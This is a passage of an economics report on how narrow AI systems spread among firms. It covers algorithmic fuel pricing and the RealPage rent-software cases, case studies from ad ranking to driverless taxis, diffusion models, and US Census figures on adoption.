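An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used three habits instead of four, counted 30 percent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9 percent. So those figures depend on how one identifies adopters. The result for pairs of stations depended less on this. Margins rose by 38 percent when both adopted and did not change when only one did. In the draft, the rise began about a year after both had adopted. Most early adopters had therefore bought the software before anyone could have seen this gain, so something else must have persuaded them, perhaps help from their brand.

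These findings imply a different game from the one in share trading. Suppose each of two petrol stations earns 10 without the software, which costs 1, and higher margins add 3 to each station's earnings if both adopt. A lone adopter earns 9 while its rival still earns 10, so neither station has a reason to go first. Once one has adopted, the other loses nothing by holding out, but if it adopts too, both earn 12. Trading firms spend to avoid falling behind a rival that invests, whereas petrol stations gain when both adopt, at drivers' expense.

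### New rules and lawsuits

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. Prices had previously changed up to 22 times a day on average, according to the federal government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. The rule restrains software that adjusts prices constantly, but *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), its first evaluation, found that average margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. The 2021 draft had associated a rise of 3.2 cents with both of two local stations adopting such software.

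ZEW, one of the two research institutes involved, summarizes the early evaluation in *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*. The evaluation covers about 15,000 stations for two weeks before and two weeks after the change, when the Iran war was disrupting fuel prices. Smaller chains raised their margins more than large ones. Margins may have risen because a station that cuts its price in the afternoon can't reverse the cut until noon the next day, which makes cutting riskier. The higher margins suggest that limiting how often stations raise their prices is not enough to restore competition.

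The main legal action in the United States is against RealPage, which sells software that landlords use to set rents. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on private information shared by competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. In November 2025, the department filed a proposed settlement. Under it, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set rents, and could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign the features that limited cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

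Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and both sides settled to avoid the cost and risk of continuing. The settlements therefore don't prove that the software raised rents.

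Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states that want to pursue RealPage despite the federal settlement. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's separate case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Most of the federal settlement's terms concern private data, which the German stations did not need because their software could follow rivals' prices from public reports. Clark and Ershov point out that competition authorities usually look for communication between competitors, and that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law. The American cases may stop landlords from pooling records, but they would not prevent two programs from separately learning that price cuts are unprofitable.

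### A model of excessive automation

The two-firm game assumes its payoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives similar payoffs from a model in which firms replace workers who are also customers. A firm that automates keeps all the savings in labour costs, but its rivals share the loss in sales when the workers it replaced spend less. With N equal firms, each bears only 1/N of that loss.

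The basic model makes these assumptions:

- The firms are identical, and each chooses once, at the same time as the others, what share of its tasks to automate. All of them foresee the consequences.
- AI does each task more cheaply than a worker, and output stays the same. Each further task is harder to automate than the last.
- Wages are fixed. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry's products, and owners spend nothing on them.
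- Displaced workers replace only part of their lost income.

Let s be the saving on each automated task, ℓ the spending that the industry loses with it, and k a measure of how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, within the limits of zero and one. If the firms acted together to maximise their joint profits, they would automate (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, when neither share hits a limit, is

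ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

It is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms.

In the paper's illustrative example, a task costs $1 with a worker and 30 cents with AI, so s is 70 cents. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and replace 30 percent of lost wages, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $1, or 35 cents. With seven firms, the firm that automates bears only 5 cents of that loss. The table applies the formulas with k = $1.

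| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in each firm's profit, as a share of its original wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

Competition doubles the amount of automation and removes all the profit from it, but no firm in the table ends up worse off than if nobody had automated. Firms can end up worse off when the saving is smaller. In the prisoner's dilemma of the basic game, every task is equally easy to automate (k = 0) and the saving is only 20 cents, so any two firms will automate everything and each will lose 15 cents a task.

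The excess automation remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several assumptions, including fixed wages and a fixed number of firms. It disappears if displaced workers recover their full income. If they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. The paper's main policy proposal is a tax on each automated task equal to the lost spending that the firm ignores.

The value of ℓ is the model's weakest point if one applies it to a single industry. Workers might spend half their income on the products of a very large part of the economy, but the employees of an accounting-software company buy almost none of its software. If they spent 1 percent of their pay on the industry's products, ℓ would be 0.7 cents and the excess would almost vanish. The mechanism is plausible only when many industries automate at once, so it does little to explain why one firm in one industry buys a narrow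 system.

Like the two-firm game, the model also leaves customers out of its measure of loss, which adds up only profits and wages. Since output is fixed, lower spending means lower prices, so people who keep their incomes can buy more. Counting their gain would make the loss smaller.

### When firms can hold back

Firms face much less pressure to adopt when competition is weak. In the basic game, a lone adopter gains 3 while its rival loses 4. Suppose the rival's entire loss comes from customers switching to the adopter. If those customers could not switch, the adopter would earn 9 instead of 13, less than the 10 it earned before adopting. The system would then have to pay for itself through lower costs or better products, as in the break-even test. A local monopolist may still adopt for other reasons. Some German gas stations without a local competitor bought pricing software, even though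 it did not measurably raise their margins.

Small savings can also keep firms from automating, especially when there are few firms. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, no firm automates if the number of firms, N, is at or below ℓ/s, where ℓ is the spending the industry loses when a task is automated and s is the firm's saving on that task. If a task costs $1 with a worker and 90 cents with AI, and the industry still loses 35 cents of spending, the threshold is 3.5, so two or three firms would keep using workers but four would start to automate.

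Quick imitation can also discourage a firm from going first. Suppose the rival in the basic game copies the system after a while, so that the leader earns at a rate of 13 until then and 8 afterwards. For the leader to average more than the 10 it would earn if nobody adopted, its head start has to last more than 40 percent of the system's useful life. If the system lasts five years and a rival can copy it within six months, a firm that expects to be copied does better not to adopt. The same logic discourages price cuts when software matches them at once. This restraint is fragile, because a firm that expects its rival to adopt immediately still does better to adopt at the same time. Firms in the model of excessive automation cannot wait, because they choose only once.

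Some systems are easier to copy than others. Any bank can buy an off-the-shelf fraud detector, so an early buyer's lead is short. A manufacturer that trains software on its own photographs of broken parts keeps its lead longer.

If customers prefer dealing with people, a firm may gain by keeping its staff when its rival adopts. Suppose that when one firm in the basic game replaces its staff with a machine, some of its customers leave for the other firm. The adopter might then earn 9 and its rival 11. A firm whose rival has adopted would earn 11 by keeping its staff and 8 by adopting, so neither firm would adopt. This result depends on customers noticing the difference and caring enough to leave. A patient may insist on a human therapist, but few bank customers know or care what checks their card payments.

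## Which narrow systems have spread in civilian life, and why?

Banks have used machine-learned software to check card payments since the 1990s, while driverless taxis still operate in a limited number of cities. Some of the world's richest companies have competed for more than a decade to build a driverless taxi, so competition alone can't explain the difference. The histories of five systems suggest that other factors matter too, including the records an industry already keeps and who pays when something goes wrong.

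### Ranking advertisements and feeds

A website has far more advertisements and posts than it can show one person. Ranking software predicts how that person will respond to each item and orders the items accordingly. For advertisements, the simplest method multiplies the advertiser's bid for a click by the predicted chance of a click. An ad with a $2 bid and a 1 percent chance of a click would bring in about $20 per thousand viewings. An ad with a $1 bid and a 3 percent chance would bring in about $30, so the software ranks it first.

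Early websites sold banner space at a flat price, and the first search auctions gave the top place to the highest bidder. Google began including click rates in its ad ranking in 2002. Social networks originally listed posts by time. Facebook began ranking them by predicted interest in about 2009, and Twitter and Instagram did the same in 2016.

Nearly all large platforms now use ranking. Meta, which ranks the feeds on Facebook and Instagram, counted about 3.5 billion daily users across its apps in late 2025. Google's search business earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 percent more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Clicks on Google's ads rose 8 percent and the price per click rose 4 percent (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026), which together account for the growth. These figures show the size of the market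 that ranking serves, but not how much ranking adds to it.

Conditions strongly favored the spread of models that rank social media feeds. Each viewing produces a free record of whether the person clicked. An engineer can try a new model on 1 percent of users and compare revenue within days. A bad prediction costs a fraction of a cent, and the company that builds the ranker keeps the extra revenue. The harm from posts that are engaging but bad for people falls mostly on users and does little to slow adoption. No regulator had to approve ranking in advance. Since 2023, the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but ranked feeds had become standard long before then.

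### Scoring card payments

Fraud software uses details such as the amount, the shop, the location and the cardholder's past purchases to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent. It returns a score in a fraction of a second, and the bank approves the payment, declines it or contacts the customer. Banks previously relied on fixed rules, such as a limit on foreign purchases, and on clerks who reviewed suspicious accounts afterwards. The American company HNC Software launched Falcon, a neural network that detects card fraud, in 1992, and large card issuers adopted it during that decade. Visa, which says it scores every payment that crosses its network, processed more than 250 billion payments in the year to September 2025.

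Banks already kept the records that fraud-detection software needs, to bill their customers. Feedback is slower than for advertising but still good, since a customer can confirm a payment by text message within minutes, though a formal dispute may take months. Banks could also add the software to their existing approval process without redesigning it.

The law gives banks a strong reason to pay for fraud detection. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, so banks and shops bear nearly all the losses. When a fraudster tricked a British customer into transferring money, the bank that received it used to have little to lose. Since October 2024, Britain's payments regulator has required banks to refund most such victims, up to £85,000, and to split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. Receiving banks now gain by finding the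 accounts that fraudsters use. The rule made detection more valuable to these banks without changing the data or the software, so it would be a good test of whether liability leads banks to adopt detection systems if they published when they bought them.

### Medical images: clearance and use

Image-reading software marks suspected tumours or fractures, measures organs, or moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read almost every scan, so the software has replaced very little of their work so far. Sales in the United States require authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a list of AI-enabled devices.

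The FDA had authorised 42 of the listed AI medical devices by the end of 2015, and it authorised 335 in 2025 alone. The list reached 1,614 entries with the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* puts the number for radiology at 1,230. About 97 percent of the devices cleared through 2023 took the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The count measures how many devices companies may sell, regardless of how many hospitals have bought them.

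Hospital surveys are better evidence of use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a national survey of 2,203 hospitals that 55 percent used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. In Britain, 58 percent of radiology departments used AI to find features on scans that year, and 75 percent used it for some purpose, according to a Royal College of Radiologists census reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. In a 2022 American survey described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), 44 percent of 491 respondents used imaging AI. That survey sampled differently, so the rise from 44 to 55 percent is only a rough guide to growth.

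Insurance claims suggest far less use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of 16 million American adults from 2018 to 2023 for 11 kinds of AI service that doctors can bill separately. They found 14,133 uses, involving about one adult in 1,900. Of these uses, 75 percent were of a single service that estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan, which can spare a patient an invasive test.

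Neither type of evidence measures the share of scans that AI helps to read. Surveys count a hospital as a user even if it runs only one program on one scanner. Claims omit software that hospitals pay for from their own budgets or that comes built into scanners, which probably includes most imaging AI. The true share must lie between what the surveys and the claims suggest, and it could be low even in hospitals that report using AI.

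### Who pays for imaging AI?

Insurers don't have to pay for a device just because it has been cleared for sale. The American billing system gives established services a "Category 1" code, which insurers use for payment, and gives many new ones a "Category 3" code, which mainly tracks their use. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*, few imaging products have reached Category 1, mostly because their makers have not run studies that show a clear benefit to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every device cleared by December 2025 and found evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital for only three.

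Even a billing code does not guarantee payment. Radiologists submitted 53,586 claims for AI services to Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, in 2023, and Medicare paid 31.8 percent of them. Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, reports that the heart-scan service made up 91 percent of all paid claims from 2018 to 2023. The payments totaled only $8 million over those six years. The researchers could not tell why Medicare refused the unpaid claims.

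So a typical hospital buys imaging AI out of its own budget and hopes to recover the cost in staff time. The British census found no overall reduction in radiologists' workloads. In the United States, Black Book Research's *Black Book RSNA Flash Poll* surveyed 212 hospital and radiology leaders, and only 24 percent of organisations using imaging AI reported a clear, measured financial return. This was a quick poll by a market-research firm, but it is consistent with hospitals buying the technology without proof that it pays. Some are short of radiologists, and others may be copying their peers. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to use AI of any kind, as one would expect of a discretionary purchase.

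An older product is better evidence of what payment can do. In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and a few years later Medicare began to pay extra for such software. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85 percent of cancers with it and 87 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Payment had helped the product spread across the country without evidence that it improved diagnosis. Current mammography software uses much better methods, so this result is no guide to its accuracy. But payers could repeat the mistake if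 they reward use before anyone has measured the benefit.

### Forecasting the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics for every cell, one short time step after another, on a supercomputer. A machine-learned model learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead from its present state. Each prediction then becomes the input for the next. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of records. It beat the leading physics-based model on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, altitudes and days ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

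Weather agencies adopted AI models quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves the weather services of 35 countries, put its own model, AIFS, into routine operation in February 2025. In July it added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts. The US agency NOAA followed in December with a set of models that it developed from GraphCast.

| | ECMWF's AIFS | NOAA's AIGFS |
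|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the agency's physics-based model | Up to 20% better on some measures | Better on many large-scale measures and on the tracks of tropical storms |
| Cost of a forecast | About a thousandth of the energy | 0.3% of the computing |
| Main weakness | Coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km | Worse at predicting the strength of tropical storms |

The figures come from the agencies and leave out the fixed amount of computing needed for training. A new forecast uses 0.3 percent of the computing of an old one, so NOAA could run more than 300 in its place. The extra runs would be useful because forecasters judge how certain a forecast is by running the model many times from slightly different starting points.

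Both agencies still run their physics-based models, and for now the learned models supplement them with forecasts that take little computing power. The learned models take their starting conditions from a system that combines observations with a physics-based forecast, and they learned from historical records that were also produced partly with physics-based models.

Commercial rivalry explains weather agencies' adoption of AI forecasting less well than it explains the spread of fraud detection. A national weather service rarely loses its main customer, the government, to a competitor. Companies such as Google, Huawei and Nvidia still put pressure on the agencies by publishing models that matched or beat official forecasts. The agencies could check those results against their own records before changing anything, because they already scored every forecast against the weather that followed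 and much of the data was free.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis replace paid taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Some of these services began with limited access. On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a car. Waymo does not disclose how many cars it runs in each area, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), so no comparable public figures exist for the national fleet.

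California is the best place to measure robotaxi use because it requires detailed reports. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the weekly figure was 50 percent higher than a year earlier but only 8 percent above April's peak. Growth had stalled over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

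Waymo's cars still need help from people. Between July and September, its remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, which is about four times per hundred rides, or roughly 73 times an hour. If each case took ten minutes, which is only a guess, about 12 people would be busy on average, for a service that gave more than four million rides in the quarter. Remote help therefore probably costs little compared with the drivers' wages it replaces. This estimate excludes the people Waymo needs to clean, charge, repair and recover cars.

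Empty driving may be a bigger problem. In the same quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been preparing new areas. Alphabet does not report Waymo's results separately, but the division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Investors are still paying for much of the expansion, hoping that a larger service will cover its fixed costs.

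Regulators decide where driverless taxis may carry paying passengers. In August 2026, California approved an expansion that raised the number of counties in Waymo's reports from five to 18. Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because the state said Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo had the same kinds of permit in San Francisco and kept operating.

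### The six factors

The table compares the systems on six conditions that could speed up or slow down adoption.

| | Ranking | Card fraud | Medical images | Weather | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data already collected** | Yes, from every viewing | Yes, from every payment | Partly; hospitals hold the scans separately, often without a confirmed diagnosis | Yes, over decades and often free | Mostly no; companies must drive to collect it |
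| **Feedback on errors** | Seconds | Minutes to months | Days to years | Hours to days | Immediate for a bad stop, very slow for rare fatal crashes |
| **Cost of a mistake** | Under a cent | Usually a few dollars to hundreds | Possibly a missed cancer, unless the radiologist sees it | Possibly a missed storm, unless other models show it | Possibly a death, with no driver to step in |
| **Fit with existing work** | Changes one step in software | Changes one step in software | Adds a step to the radiologist's work | Runs beside the old model | Needs new fleets, depots and remote staff |
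| **Who pays and who benefits** | The platform does both | Banks and shops do both | Hospitals pay; patients and insurers may get much of the benefit | Taxpayers do both | Investors pay; riders benefit |
| **Permission and liability** | No prior approval, little liability | No prior approval, losses fall on banks and shops | Clearance before sale; the doctor remains responsible | The agency decides for itself | Permits in some states; the operator answers for crashes |

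Mistakes seem to matter most when nobody can catch them. Image-reading software and driverless taxis can both make fatal errors, yet more than half of US hospitals use the software. A radiologist checks its output, so a hospital can start with a program that is right most of the time. A taxi company saves the driver's wage only once the car has no driver, and by then the system must handle nearly everything that happens on the road. As with the vision systems of Li and colleagues, the last few percent of accuracy cost the most, and only the taxi company has to pay for them.

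Slow feedback makes this worse. Crashes involving human drivers in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be 0.4 deaths over the 33.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter, so a quarter with no deaths would be almost no evidence that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. Minor collisions are more informative because they are more common. Waymo reported 201, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which California has published comparable data.

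Fit with existing work also helps to explain differences within medicine. Hospitals that used Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than otherwise similar hospitals with other suppliers. Hospitals in multi-hospital groups were 24 points more likely to use it than otherwise similar independent hospitals, perhaps because a group can spread the fixed cost of choosing and installing software. Both estimates, by Richwine and colleagues, cover all predictive AI. Imaging AI depends less on the records supplier, since 73 percent of hospitals that have it got it entirely from other sources.

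The effect of requiring regulatory permission is harder to judge. The same survey found that 73 percent of hospitals used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Most of these products can go on sale without FDA clearance, and they spread much faster than imaging AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* reports that all 43 health systems in another survey had begun to adopt them. But they may also have spread faster because a mistake in a draft does less harm than a missed tumour, and because doctors notice the time saved on the same day. Clearance can't be the main obstacle to imaging AI, because hospitals already have more than a thousand cleared products to choose from.

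### A system that did not spread

If the six factors are useful, they should also help explain the failure of automated screening for diabetic eye disease, which looked like a strong candidate to spread. Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, and many patients miss their recommended regular eye examinations. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. In the trial that supported authorisation, it detected 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it.

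Several usual obstacles were absent. The system was allowed to work alone, its maker accepted responsibility for the software's errors, and this kind of screening got a permanent billing code in 2021. Yet in the claims that Zhang and colleagues searched, the ten services other than the heart scan, including retinal screening, accounted for only 3,558 uses in six years. If just 5 percent of the 16 million adults had diabetes, a cautious assumption, that would be fewer than one use for every 200 diabetic patients, even if every use had been an eye test. The claims leave out tests that nobody billed and stop at 2023, so actual use may have been higher and may have grown since. Even so, recorded use was very low for a system that had been permitted for five years.

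The most likely reasons are that the test fits poorly into a general clinic's work, and that the clinic pays for it while patients and insurers get most of the benefit of preventing blindness. The clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, find time for the test during a visit about something else, and arrange specialist appointments for patients who test positive. Suppose the camera and training cost $20,000 and the clinic keeps $15 per test after its other costs. At 300 tests a year, it would need more than four years to recover the money. A large clinic doing 3,000 tests a year would need about five months.

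Imaging AI in hospitals, by contrast, fit well but seldom brought separate payment from insurers. Hospitals already had the scanners, radiologists and digital archives, and a big department reads enough scans to spread the cost. This suggests that a billing code can't make up for a poor fit at small scale. The mammography software had both a good fit and extra payment, and it reached most of its market within about a decade.

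The test also shows that the list of factors explains the failure of retinal screening better than it would have predicted it, because the factors are not weighted. Someone who simply counted the favourable ones in 2018 might have predicted success, since accuracy, permission and liability all looked good and payment was on its way.

### Which factors can't the five cases separate?

Five cases are too few to measure the effects of six factors, and the factors tend to occur together. Ranking, fraud detection and weather forecasting all had abundant data and fairly quick feedback. All three fitted into existing work, and the organisation that ran the system could decide on its own to adopt it. Any or all of these conditions could explain why the three systems entered routine use with little resistance.

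The effects of plentiful data and quick feedback are the hardest to separate, because an industry that records every outcome automatically has both a large archive to learn from and a quick way to find errors. Separating them would require a system with plenty of historical data but slow feedback. Breast screening comes close, because hospitals hold millions of old mammograms but may not learn for a year or more that a radiologist missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47 percent of 215 specialists surveyed had introduced AI for cancer detection, but sales pressure and staff shortages could explain that as easily as data could.

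The harm a mistake can do is similarly hard to separate from regulation, since governments require approval mainly where mistakes are dangerous. Weather forecasting is a partial exception. A bad forecast can lead to deaths, yet agencies needed no outside approval. They also kept forecasters and the older models in place, so we can't tell from this case whether having no regulator or having a backup made adoption easier.

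Some of the difference in reach between systems may also be temporary, because fraud detection has had more than 30 years to spread and driverless taxis only six. Age doesn't explain all of it, though, since weather models went from research papers to daily use in about two years. Comparing one system before and after a rule change, as when Medicare began to pay for mammography software, is more informative than comparing different systems. But the mammography software was new and might have spread anyway, so the best evidence would come from similar hospitals that faced different payment rules at the same time.

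## How fast does AI spread among firms, and which models describe it?

Economists use diffusion models to describe how quickly systems such as fraud detectors and AI weather models spread. In many of these models, adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off, but the reason some firms adopt earlier than others differs between models. In the Bass model, firms learn about a system from one another, while in threshold models they wait until it is cheap enough. Two other models describe competition between systems. In the increasing-returns model, a system with an early lead attracts more users. In the replicator model, the system that grows faster gradually takes over the market.

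### Learning from other firms

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published his model in 1969 to predict sales of new consumer goods:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters that have adopted, and dF/dt is how fast that share grows. Each year, a firm without the system has some chance of adopting it. Part of that chance, p, comes from outside sources such as advertising and consultants, and stays constant. The other part, qF, comes from earlier adopters and rises with their number. The last factor, 1 − F, is the share yet to adopt.

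If p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, nearly all adoption at first comes from outside sources, which persuade about 1 percent of the potential adopters a year. Once 2.5 percent have adopted, earlier adopters have as much influence as outside sources (0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01). Adoption then speeds up until too few firms are left to persuade. The adoption rate peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is ln 40/0.41, or about 9, when just under half the eventual adopters have the system. With q = 0.6, the peak comes at about year 6.7. After five years, 14 percent have adopted with q = 0.4 and 25 percent with q = 0.6.

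The model leaves out prices and profits, and q combines several reasons for following other firms, such as their good results, the fear of losing customers to them, and fashion. Some firms may not know how common AI has become. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports on a euro-area study which suggests that publicising the number of adopters could speed up the spread of AI. If so, official statistics on adoption could raise q.

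### Waiting for costs to fall

In a threshold model, firms may ignore each other. Each adopts when the cost of the system falls below its own break-even cost. The economic historian Paul David used this idea in the 1960s to explain why many American farmers were slow to buy mechanical reapers, which paid for themselves only on farms above a certain size. Similarly, halving the cost of building and maintaining the bakeries' camera system would lower its break-even size from about 222 bakers to about 111.

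If an AI system is profitable for every firm with at least 250 employees, and falling costs gradually lower that threshold, the path of adoption depends on how many firms are just below it at any given time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the distribution of American firms by size.

| Smallest firm for which the system pays | Share of firms that adopt | Share of employees who work at those firms |
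|---|---|---|
| 250 employees | 0.9% | 56% |
| 100 employees | 2.4% | 66% |
| 50 employees | 5.0% | 74% |
| 1 employee | 100% | 100% |

When the size limit for adoption falls to 50 employees, only a small share of firms have adopted, but they employ nearly three-quarters of workers. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, so most of the growth in the number of adopters comes at the end. Whether a system appears to be spreading quickly therefore depends on whether economists count firms or employees.

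### Early luck and lock-in

The first two models assume a system has no competitors. In the 1980s, the economist W. Brian Arthur studied what happens when firms choose between rival systems that become more valuable as more people use them, a condition called increasing returns.

Suppose firms choose one at a time between systems A and B. For half the firms, A is worth 12 and B is worth 6. For the other half, A is worth 6 and B is worth 10. Each earlier user adds 1 to a system's value, perhaps because more consultants know how to install it. Before counting other users, A is worth 9 to the average firm and B is worth 8, so A is the better system overall.

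The first few firms choose the system that suits them. Once A leads by five users, even the firms that suit B choose A, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. Once B leads by seven, even the firms that suit A choose B. After either point, every new firm chooses the leader. If the two kinds of firm arrive in random order, each early arrival raises or lowers A's lead by one, like a coin toss. The chance that B gets seven ahead before A gets five ahead is 5/12, so B, the weaker system, wins the market about 42 percent of the time.

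*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) lists three sources of increasing returns. A high fixed cost is spread over more customers as sales grow. Users may benefit directly from each other. And a popular design attracts investment in skills, equipment and compatible products, which makes it more popular. The standard example of lock-in to a weaker design is the QWERTY keyboard, although the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was any better. Models can easily produce this kind of lock-in, but it is hard to prove that it has happened, because nobody knows how good the losing design would have become with the same investment.

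In AI, luck can also come from hardware. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Deep learning trains large networks of artificial neurons. Researchers introduced many of its main concepts between the 1950s and the 1980s but could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics chips developed for video games. Deep learning's success then brought in money for more data and computing, which strengthened its position.

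Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in by measuring the range of topics in AI preprints. They found that this range had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was narrower and more influential than university research. These findings fit the first steps towards lock-in, but they don't show that the neglected methods would have worked better. The large returns from deep learning since 2022 also make it harder to argue that researchers chose badly. The risk of neglecting a better method is greater for some uses than others. Advertising has plenty of data for deep learning, but a field with little data or a strong need for explanations might be better served by a method that few people now develop.

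### Taking share from a rival

The replicator model comes from biology. A system's share of the market rises when its use grows faster than the average for all systems, and falls when it grows more slowly. Suppose system A has 10 percent of users and grows 20 percent a year, while its only rival, B, grows 10 percent. After a year, A's share is

(0.1 × 1.2)/(0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1) = 10.8 percent

The ratio of A's users to B's rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each year. For A to reach half the market, the ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 1, which takes ln 9/ln(1.2/1.1), or about 25 years. If A grows 50 percent a year instead, it takes about 7 years.

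Small advantages therefore take effect slowly, and B keeps gaining users while it loses market share. In the slower case, it has more than ten times as many users after 25 years as at the start, and its maker might see no cause for alarm for most of that time.

The replicator model has no randomness, so the same starting shares and growth rates always produce the same winner. Its least realistic assumption is that growth rates stay constant. B's developers would have 25 years to copy whatever made A better, and someone else could introduce a third system. A narrow system with a modest advantage may therefore not have time to displace its rivals.

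### The Census figures

The US Census Bureau provides the most frequent official figures on AI use by firms. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and contacts one group every two weeks, so each business can respond once every 12 weeks. In September 2023, the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent at first to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*.

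Growth seems to have sped up. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two connected straight lines to the series and found that the slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory because the date came from the fitting procedure. The Census Bureau had also begun collecting answers from a new sample 13 days earlier, on 12 August, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. If the new businesses happened to use more AI than the old ones, part of that difference would appear as faster growth in a model made of connected lines.

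In November 2025, the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18 percent. Most of this jump came from the wording. A government shutdown had also stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, so the old and new answers are well over a month apart. Allen found that the jump varied greatly by industry. The rate for manufacturers more than doubled, from about 5 to 12 percent, while the rate for professional services rose by less than half, from about 23 to 33 percent. Many manufacturers were probably using AI in the office but not on the production line.

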